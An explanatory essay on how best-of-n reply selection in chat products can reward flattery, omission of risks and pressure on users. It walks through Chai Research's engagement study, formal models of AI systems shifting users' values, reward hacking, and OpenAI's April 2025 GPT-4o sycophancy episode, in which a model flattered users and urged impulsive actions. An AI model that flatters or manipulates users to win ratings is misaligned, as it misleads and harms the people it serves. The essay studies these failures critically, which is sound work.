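# What to select replies for, other than the user's predicted immediate reaction

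## How choosing among candidate replies can reward influence over the user

In an AI chat product that uses reply selection, a language model writes several replies to the user's message, separate software scores each reply, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The company running the product decides what the score represents. An easy and obvious choice is the user's predicted immediate reaction, meaning what the user will do or feel on reading the reply. Chat products record such reactions in bulk. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on training chatbots from these records, lists the thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the heart emoji, the tone of the user's next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether the user comes back the next day.

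A reply can get a good reaction because it is useful, or because it flatters the user, leaves out what they would not like to hear, or makes it unpleasant to disagree or end the conversation. A score that predicts only the reaction rewards these kinds of influence as much as usefulness.

Instead of the user's predicted immediate reaction, the company could score replies by whether the user would endorse them after time and thought, by their accuracy, by signs of the user's long-run wellbeing, or by the approval of a judge who is not the user. It could also keep an imperfect score but rely on it less, by capping it or by picking at random among the high-scoring replies. Each of these changes might remove the reward for influence or only move it somewhere harder to see, depending on how engineers build the score and how the software uses it.

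### From several replies to one

For each message, a language model called the generator writes n replies, which form the candidate pool. A scorer, which may be a second model or a simple rule, gives each candidate a number. The software sends only the candidate with the highest number, a choosing rule that engineers call best-of-n. The scorer and the choosing rule together make up the selection layer.

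*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, treats the generator as a black box inside a larger program. A company can therefore add a selection layer to a model it rents from another company. The survey's formal account starts from how acceptable an output is to the user, which in practice nobody knows how to measure. A reward function stands in for that acceptability, and a learned scoring function may stand in for the reward function, which would leave the score used to choose a reply two steps removed from the real aim.

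Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's café. All the numbers in this example are invented. The generator writes four replies, and the scorer predicts the user's immediate reaction to each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | What it does | Predicted immediate reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Praises the plan and omits the risk | 0.90 |
| B | States the risk and asks what loss the user could bear | 0.60 |
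| C | States the risk, then urges the user to see any loss as the price of courage | 0.80 |
| D | Says that it depends and suggests an adviser | 0.40 |

A scores highest, so the user reads A and never sees the other three, including B, the only one containing a question about how much the user can afford to lose. If the generator had not written A, the layer would have sent C.

Training adjusts the model's weights and changes how it writes from then on, whereas a selection layer can only send replies the generator already writes. If no candidate mentions the risk, the scorer can't add it. With only one candidate (n = 1), the product is just the plain generator, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

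A company can undo this separation by training the model to write the winning kind of reply at the first attempt. This saves computing, since generating n replies to send one takes roughly n times as much. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) presents a training method that does this, using the best and worst of n replies as examples. The resulting model imitates best-of-n while generating only one reply. This training also puts any bias the scorer had into the generator's weights.

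### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Each reply that the generator might write to a given message has a rank by score, u, which runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A reply at u = 0.7 outscores 70% of what the generator would write. A single reply drawn at random is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale.

Now draw n replies independently and keep the best. The best one lies at or below some level t only if all n of them do, and that happens with probability t^n. Differentiating gives the density of the sent reply's percentile:

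n·u^(n−1)

With n candidates, the sent reply's average rank within the generator's own output is n/(n+1), which is the 80th percentile for four candidates and the 94th for sixteen. With sixteen, replies from the very top of the ranking are sixteen times as likely to be sent as under a single draw, and replies from the middle are almost never sent. Gui and colleagues show that n/(n+1) is also the win rate, the chance that the sent reply outscores a fresh reply from the plain generator. Beirami and colleagues show that this is strictly an upper bound, because a real model has a finite number of possible replies and may write the same one twice. For long and varied replies, repeats are rare and the difference is small.

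These formulas depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. In the café example, reply A beats reply C by 0.10, but it would also be sent if it won by 0.001. A slight but consistent bias towards praise in the scorer will therefore decide many close comparisons.

Pool size also matters. Suppose that one in ten of the generator's replies to the café question is of the same kind as A, and that replies of this kind always outscore the others. The layer then sends one whenever the pool contains at least one.

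| Candidates (n) | Mean percentile of the sent reply | Chance that the user gets a reply of A's kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10% |
| 4 | 80 | 34% |
| 16 | 94 | 81% |

The generator is the same in all three rows, but a habit it shows one time in ten ends up in four out of five of the product's replies.

Real scorers are rarely so one-sided, but a general result covers the milder cases. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study language models' tendency to endorse false beliefs that users have expressed. They prove that best-of-n changes the rate of any behaviour by exactly n times the covariance, across the generator's own replies, between the behaviour and the weight u^(n−1). Selection therefore increases flattery when flattering replies are over-represented among the high scorers, and reduces it when they are under-represented. Suppose a fifth of the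 generator's replies flatter, and their share rises evenly from zero at the bottom of the ranking to 40% at the top. The product then flatters 20% of the time with one candidate, 32% with four and about 38% with sixteen. The rate can never pass 40%, the share among the very highest scorers.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies a bias in the score but does not create it. Selection increases flattery only if the generator sometimes flatters and the score favors flattery. If the generator never flatters, the covariance is zero and the layer has nothing to amplify. With enough candidates, the score can also keep rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

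### An early case: Chai Research, 2023

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In March 2023, its researchers published the results of testing a system on the app's users that selected replies by predicted engagement (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). They generated the replies with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by 2026 standards, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it dull.

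The researchers took their labels from what users did in 50 million partial conversations, rather than paying people to judge replies. The first kind of label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent more messages afterward, and marked down the last reply or replies before the user left. The second counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for another version. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. A small model, GPT-2 in most of the tests, learned to predict these labels. For each message, the generator then wrote four replies, the small model scored them, and the app kept the highest-scoring one.

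In live tests, the team compared the chatbot with and without the scorer. A scorer trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the conversation would continue lengthened the average conversation by 51%. One trained on as many examples to predict retries lengthened it by 21%. The largest increase in any of the experiments was about 70%. Going from four candidates to eight added a further 6.9%, and going to sixteen added 13.6%, though the paper gives no margin of error for the last figure. One second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3%. The company stayed with four candidates after weighing cost and delay against quality.

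A thirty-day test on new users is more informative because it compared the labels with each other. The scorer that predicted continuation lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1% relative to the comparison group. The scorer that predicted no retry lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Predicting both events together raised retention by 30.3%. Conversation length and retention are both treated as measures of "engagement", but the label that increased length the most increased retention the least, which nobody could have predicted from the label's name.

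The scorer also worked with a generator it had not been paired with before, a differently tuned version of GPT-J. It increased conversation length by about 37 percentage points, about as much as it had with the original. This is good evidence that selection alone, without any change to the generator's weights, can change how people behave towards a product.

Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, so their result is not evidence of manipulation. They did not check whether the winning replies flattered users more, whether users came to believe anything false, or whether the people who stayed were better off for staying. A livelier story also keeps a reader on the app. The study shows how strongly choosing among replies can affect engagement, but it does not establish what about the chosen replies kept users engaged.

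Three later systems also predict engagement or rank candidates, but they don't choose among finished replies at the moment of sending, as Chai's did. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Predictions of whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and of whether the user would give a thumbs-up, helped to pick which of several replies went into the training data, and so changed the model that generates the replies. Paid annotators' preferences remained the main signal. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, starts from a model that predicts whether the user will return within six hours, and uses it to decide which versions of an assistant, or which standing instructions to it, deserve a live test. *InitGen* (2026) covers the assistant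 on OPPO's phones, where one model proposes a set of opening queries and a ranking stage picks among them, for over 150 million users a month. These systems show that companies currently use predictions of engagement, and that generating and ranking candidates is practical at a very large scale.

### Why the score favours flattery, omission and pressure

A selection layer can send flattering replies even if no engineer wants it to. The scorer learns from pairs of replies and reactions, and a thumbs-up is recorded the same way whether the reply informed the user or flattered them. If praise has tended to please people in the past, the scorer will predict better reactions to replies that contain it, and this may go unnoticed because nobody wrote it down as a rule.

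Selecting for the user's immediate reaction favors replies that leave out risks. The user reacts to reply A within a minute or so, and if the café fails a year later, that reaction is already in the data as a success. Mentioning the risk makes the immediate reaction worse, because bad news is unwelcome, while the label doesn't capture any harm from leaving the risk out. The same problem affects any advice whose results come after the rating, which includes most important advice.

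Pressure is the least obvious of the three. Reply C states the risk, so it would pass a check for missing facts. But it also tells the user how to feel about a loss, and makes going ahead look brave and holding back look timid. People who have just been called brave tend to react well. If the label is a further message from the user rather than a thumbs-up, pressure can take other forms, such as a closing question that is awkward to leave unanswered.

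The best recent measurement of how far people's reactions lean this way is less alarming than the account above. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of people's comparisons between language model replies. They graded each reply for how far it agreed with the user, counting omission of a relevant concern as a form of agreement. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of this preference for agreement also occurred where agreement was right, for instance on factual claims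 that were true.

The gap varied widely around that average. On moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment, where raters marginally preferred the reply that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to what each project asked of its raters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may simply pick the answer they like. Of the three projects, this is the closest to what an immediate-reaction scorer learns from, so the 23.4-point gap is probably the relevant one for the café. But raters there were comparing two texts, often with nothing at stake. These data don't show whether someone with savings to invest and a friend to please would lean further towards praise or become more careful.

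Even a slight bias in the scores matters, because best-of-n picks the top-scoring reply however small its lead, and it does so at every message. Influence here means any change that a reply causes in the user's beliefs, values, feelings or habits. Good advice causes plenty of these changes, so the remedy cannot be a layer that avoids influence altogether. If reply B works, the user comes away with a different view of the risk and perhaps a different plan, which is what they asked for. Reply D changes the user least of the four, so a product that minimised influence would send D, or something like it, to everyone.

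The immediate-reaction score has a narrower fault, which is that it rises with any change in the user that produces a good reaction, whether or not the change is well founded. B and C are both truthful about the café, and both may change what the user does. B offers a fact and a question and leaves the user to weigh the decision. C influences the standard by which the user will later judge the result. A user persuaded by C could lose the money and still call it good advice a year later.

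## Three ways a new target can still reward influence

A company that stops selecting for the user's immediate reaction needs to check whether its new target also rewards influence. It can test any target by comparing two replies that are equal in what the target is meant to measure, where one changes the user more, in a direction that raises scores. If that reply scores higher, the target rewards influence.

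A target fails this test when a reply scores higher because it changed the user. A target can still reward good advice and pass. In the café example, it can give reply B credit for stating a real risk, and it would give the same credit if the user dismissed the warning.

Two real replies always differ in other ways too, so engineers can only approximate the test, for instance by rewriting a reply to sound more flattering or more confident without changing its content. They can also trace where a score gets its information, because it can reward influence in three ways. The score may directly include the user's state after the reply. The scorer may be open to persuasion, or may have learned from the approval of people who were. Or, even if the score itself leaves out users' reactions, engineers may use them when they retrain the scorer or run product tests to decide which version to keep.

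### When the reply also changes the standard

Write u for the user's state before the reply: their beliefs, values and mood. (In the arithmetic of best-of-n the same letter stood for a percentile rank.) Reading reply y moves the user to a new state:

u′ = T(u, y)

T stands for how replies change this particular person. Nobody knows T in detail, but it depends on y, which is enough for the argument.

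A score can be based only on facts about the world, such as how often new cafés close. It can also be based on how good the outcome of the reply is, judged either by the standard the user held at u or by the one they hold at u′. If the standard at u′ is used, the reply y affects the score twice, by changing what happens and by changing the standard used to judge it.

Suppose B and C state the café's risk equally accurately, the user invests after reading either one, and the café fails. The numbers are again invented. The user would rate advice that ended this way at 0.3 by their old standard. B doesn't change that standard, but C leads the user to see a loss as part of being brave.

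| What the score uses | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: accuracy of the stated risk | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The user's standard at u | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The user's standard at u′ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Only the score at u′ fails the test, but the other two have limits. A score based on facts is safe only if the reply can't change those facts by changing the user. The share of cafés that close within five years meets this condition, but whether the user opens the app tomorrow doesn't, because a flattering reply can make that more likely. A score at u preserves the user's mistakes. Someone who believes that cafés hardly ever fail would mark B down as gloomy, so B would get a low score even if they later came to value the correction.

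The immediate reaction is already a judgement at u′, because the user presses the thumbs-up after reading the reply, and a reaction collected a week or a year later is still a judgement at u′. A delay lets the user learn real information, such as the café's accounts. But it also gives the product more messages in which to change the user, and the changed user more time to approve of the change.

### A model in which the person's values can change

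Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that gives each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

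An ordinary Markov decision process has a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate a step. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, and in it an action can change θ as well as the outside world. For a chat product, each reply is an action and θ is what the previous pages called u.

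Such a process may have no policy that is best under every reward function the person could come to have, because a person in one state can disagree with the same person in another. The process is then "normatively ambiguous", and the designers must choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition is broader than the test above because it also covers helpful changes and side effects that add nothing to the score.

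In their main example, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing at each step. Bob starts as a sceptic. Seeing the theories once makes him a believer, and one step without them makes him a sceptic again. As a sceptic, he rates a step with the theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. As a believer, he rates a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100.

Suppose the objective is the sum of Bob's ratings, with each step rated by Bob as he is when that step begins. The first showing lowers the total by 110 points compared with leaving him alone, because he rates it −100 instead of 10. Each later showing raises the total by 90, because Bob is now a believer and rates it 100, whereas if he had stayed a sceptic he would have rated being left alone 10.

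| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although he hated the idea at first. If Bob instead rates everything at the end, converting him scores higher even with a horizon of one step, by 100 to 10, because by then he is no longer the sceptic who would have objected.

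Adding up the ratings assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. A defender of the sum could say that if the believer really gets that much out of conspiracy theories, perhaps converting Bob is right, and if it is wrong, perhaps the sceptic should have rated it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that such corrections have no natural end, because if the sceptic may lower his rating to prevent the conversion, the believer may raise his to bring it about.

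Rewarding influence is harder to defend in another of their examples. A person rates inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. After the influence, they rate inaction at 25 and the influencing action at 20. They prefer inaction both before and after, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 25. The objective rewards the influence even though it only made the person give higher ratings. A chat reply that puts the user in a warm mood has a similar effect if it raises the ratings of every later reply.

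Ratings alone also can't establish whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give Bob's ratings to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates it at 100. Many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana, or would at least be unsure. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on ratings can treat them differently. Somebody has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, and for a selection layer the company makes that judgment, even if it doesn't realise it.

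### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which amounts to a choice of judge.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Convert him if there are three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Convert him at any horizon |
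| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone, but keep him a believer if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only for policies that leave their development as it would have been | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone while he is a sceptic, feed him conspiracy theories once he believes |
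| Privileged reward | One state that the designers pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common practice is closest to real-time reward and final reward. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's comparisons between replies supply the reward for training a language model, resembles final reward because people compare the replies after reading them. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, and Carroll and colleagues note that the same training can also count as myopic.

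Most of the other notions look safe with Bob but less safe with Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could talk him into it, but he would then hate the life. By his initial standard, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then rates every step at −10. Natural shifts reward and myopic reward give the same result. Under real-time reward, which did badly with Bob, the best policy is to leave Derek alone.

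Derek's case also shows that a score at u removes the reward for changing the user's standard without ensuring that the user is better off. Initial reward passes the test for rewarding influence, because changing Derek's feelings about poetry earns no extra points. The test misses his misery because it is a side effect of fulfilling his ambition, which is what the assistant is rewarded for.

The last notion in the table, ParetoUD, is named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have. The system then picks a qualifying policy if no other qualifying policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This allows some influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees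 that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. With Bob, Derek and Diana, though, some version of the person would rate any other policy worse than doing nothing, so only doing nothing qualifies. Constrained real-time reward is at least as cautious, and in most of the examples it permits only inaction.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and they doubt that a definitive answer exists. They find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their examples are tiny and use made-up ratings, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would.

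Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chat product, which has to send some reply. For a selection layer, the nearest equivalent is probably generating one candidate and sending it. But if the generator already flatters a fifth of the time, using it as the baseline treats that much flattery as natural.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on this model and objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings. The paper argues that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, so a system should maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing within limits on how it may influence them. One limit concerns conflict among the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another concerns how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events when they look back from their final state.

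Both limits leave room for the influence they are supposed to control. One judges the change by looking back from the final state, u′, so a system could meet it by producing a user who no longer minds. Conflict between wants and values falls equally whether the user's wants change to fit their values or the reverse, and the distance measures that Kanwal and Tran suggest are symmetric, so they would count the two alike. Kanwal and Tran also call for protection against manipulation and for keeping beliefs tied to evidence, and controlling the influence would depend mostly on those requirements. They present the mathematics as a sketch to build on.

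### What a longer horizon does

A score covering a longer period can be less safe than the immediate reaction, even though short-sightedness was part of what was wrong with the immediate reaction. In Bob's table, converting him lowers the score once, then raises it for as long as he stays converted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the changed person can give higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever would, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change.

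A longer horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible. A system that plans for only one message can flatter a user, but making the user dependent on it over twenty messages takes a longer plan.

However, planning further ahead leads a recommender to avoid clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned, so later recommendations do worse. A system that plans only one step ahead ignores that loss and chooses clickbait every time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same change could make a habit-forming strategy optimal when it wasn't under the short horizon. They offer this as a hypothetical and say it is still an open question how often real recommenders discover such strategies.

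The incentive to influence people need not rise or fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. In one of their constructed examples, influencing the person is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A longer horizon penalises influence that people come to regret, such as flattery they see through, and rewards influence that they come to like. It would reward reply C, if that works as described, but it would also reward a chatbot that gradually persuaded someone they couldn't decide anything without it.

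### A scorer that replies can persuade

A score can reward influence even if its formula doesn't include the user's later state. Suppose the target is accuracy, and a person or a model rates how accurate each candidate reply seems. A confident tone may raise the rating without making the reply more accurate. The user may then receive a reply that was selected because it influenced the rater.

The same thing can happen earlier, when the scorer learns from people's approval. Carroll and colleagues describe how training on human comparisons can lead a model to win over the people comparing its replies, by flattery, by an air of authority or by hiding information. A preference model, which learns from such comparisons to predict which reply people prefer, picks up whatever made the winning replies win. Most preference models assume that the chance of people preferring reply 1 to reply 2 depends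 on the difference between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two replies are equally good but one is more flattering, and people choose the flattering one 55 times out of 100, the difference in their scores is r₁ − r₂ = ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The preference model has learned the raters' tendency correctly, but whenever these two replies score highest in the pool, best-of-n sends users the flattering one, even though raters chose the other 45 times out of 100. The flattering reply's ten-point lead in this example is close to the average preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in HH-RLHF.

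Carroll and colleagues explain why it is difficult to remove the effect of flattery from a reward while keeping the effect of quality. Methods that learn a reward from people's choices mix what people want with their moods, mistaken beliefs and biases, and the usual formula treats everyone as fully informed. Separating these would require either a correct model of human error or raters who make no errors. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier results that learning people's biases is impossible in general, and they consider error-free raters unattainable. Engineers can still partly correct the reward. If a known habit such as praise raises the score when the content stays the same, they can measure the increase and penalise it, but they have to know which habit to look for.

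Asking raters whether a claim is true, instead of which reply they like, helps somewhat. Raters who have time to check the claim have less reason to reward charm. But the improvement comes from the checking, and a scorer trained only on unchecked impressions of accuracy still predicts what persuades people. Raters other than the user, whether people or models, can be persuaded too.

### Reactions that return through retraining and product tests

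A scorer that passes the test at launch may later fail it. Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, while thumbs-up data comes free with every conversation. If engineers update the scorer with that data, it moves back towards predicting users' reactions, and the company may still call it an accuracy score.

Regular retraining lets a system follow users as they change, but it doesn't protect Bob, because the system itself produced his new preferences. Once he believes in conspiracy theories, his answers to a new round of questions accurately show that he wants them, and the retrained model supplies them.

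Carroll and colleagues also show that repeated retraining can make a system optimise for the long run even if it doesn't plan ahead. Suppose a product predicts some long-run number for each candidate, such as whether the user will still be active in a month, and always sends the candidate with the highest prediction. The software chooses one item at a time, but engineers then collect data on how users behaved under this rule, retrain the predictor on it and deploy the new version. Repeating these steps is a known reinforcement learning method. Retraining evaluates the current policy, and choosing the highest prediction improves it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the product converges on the policy that maximises the long-run number, including any gain from changing users. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that real users and catalogues keep changing,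 and that recommender systems often filter and reorder items afterwards. These factors weaken the effect by an unknown amount.

The argument was written for recommender systems, but it closely fits a selection layer, which picks the candidate reply with the best predicted outcome. The layer's effective horizon is then the period the prediction covers, no matter how briefly the software processes each message.

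Product tests make user reactions a selection target again, even if the scorer never learns from them. Suppose a company tries five versions of an accuracy scorer, each on a share of its users, and keeps the one with the most return visits. This is best-of-n applied to scorers instead of replies, and the version it keeps will on average be at the 83rd percentile for return visits. If the versions differ a little in how much flattery they let through, and flattery brings people back, the company will tend to keep a flattering one, even though none of the five was built to predict return visits. Over many updates, such tests can move a product a long way towards the target the company had officially given up.

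### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, user reactions weakened a better signal. This well-documented case involved training rather than a selection layer, but the reward signals rated replies as a scorer would, and the model became more likely to write replies that rated well.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The resulting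 model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. The new signal is a likely cause, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't isolate its effect as an experiment would. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

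The checks before launch did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Part of the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result on those ratings was poor evidence that anything else had improved.

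Some expert testers who tried the model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the model's good metrics and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

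*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them unnamed. Engineers had made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much.

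The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, people who read the replies noticed something that the measurements did not detect, and OpenAI based its decision to launch on the measurements.

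Users outside the test, however, complained at once about unearned praise. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. So users' reactions don't always favour flattery, particularly when it is laughably crude. Subtler flattery might have lasted longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

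OpenAI changed its procedures as well as the model. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional trial phase for interested users, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. This last commitment most directly addresses the way user reactions can re-enter selection through product tests, because it lets OpenAI block a launch on evidence other than users' approval. Its value depends on whether OpenAI does so when the A/B results are good, as they were in April.

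OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and proposed to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. That would probably catch flattery that people tire of. But long-term satisfaction is a judgement at u′, and a user may be very satisfied even if months of conversation have made them dependent or overconfident. The new target therefore needs the same test as the old one.

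OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) also confirmed that August that the company still used return visits as a measure. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that outside experts judged safer but some users called cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A goal like that favors any version people return to more often, whatever their reason, without requiring engineers to bring back flattery.

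## Predicted endorsement on reflection

Someone who liked reply A at first may regret following it once the café has closed. To avoid this, a company can select for reflective endorsement, meaning the user's approval of a reply after they have had time to think and have learned what followed. The user can then consider consequences they couldn't have known about when they first read the reply, but the reply may have changed the user who is judging it.

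### Building a score from later verdicts

Engineers first need a set of replies whose later ratings they know. They can wait and ask real users days or weeks after a conversation, or they can show raters a simulated outcome within minutes. They then train a model to predict the later rating, r, from the user's message, x, and the reply, y:

s(x, y) = E[r | x, y]

The selection layer then uses s as its score. The user doesn't have to wait, because the delay happens while training data is being collected. Social media companies already train predictors of this kind on survey answers about posts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

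In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected later ratings from real users with a browser extension named BITE. A language model sorts the user's chatbot conversations by topic, and BITE asks for a rating if the topic is one of nine that often lead to decisions, such as travel or shopping. It then looks for an email on the same topic among those the user opens in Gmail. When the words of the email and the conversation overlap enough, BITE shows the old conversation again and asks whether it influenced a decision and whether the user would now rate it differently. A booking confirmation suggests that the user acted on travel advice but doesn't prove it.

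Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 were rated twice, 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward (p = .045). This evidence is weak because there were only eight participants, they mostly asked about homework, and trust was the only one of five qualities to pass the usual threshold of .05. The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then lowered the rating after learning that the policy no longer existed. Another said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, so the survey had changed how this person judged replies.

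In the café example, suppose the company asks users after a year whether they endorse the reply they got, and the predictor estimates the share who would say yes. The invented scores are 0.35 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.45 for D. A drops from first to last because many people who followed it lost money without knowing the risk. But the layer now sends C, whose readers knew the risk and minded the loss less.

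### Delay, missing answers and cost

If users answer after a year, the newest labels describe year-old replies, and the company may have replaced its generator several times since. Engineers can shorten the wait by estimating the final rating from earlier signs, such as a complaint in the first week. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) develops this approach for recommender systems and treats the early signs as imperfect indicators of the long-run result. If the thumbs-up is one of those signs, the score again depends partly on users' immediate reactions.

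Later ratings are also noisy. Whether someone endorses café advice after a year depends largely on how the café did, which the reply didn't determine. Engineers need almost 300 ratings for each kind of reply to reliably distinguish 70% endorsement from 80% with a conventional statistical test. With far fewer, the worse kind of reply may score higher by chance.

People will answer follow-up questions if they are paid. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK through a paid research panel, gave each a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 95% came back. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, about three quarters said they had followed the advice, so most of them had some experience to judge it by.

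Ordinary users have less reason to reply, and the unhappiest may have left. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all stay, while only 70% of the 40 dissatisfied users do. A survey of the remaining 60 satisfied and 28 dissatisfied users would show 68% satisfaction. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives the same figure from a mathematical model in which dissatisfaction lowers a user's chance of staying active by 30 percentage points.

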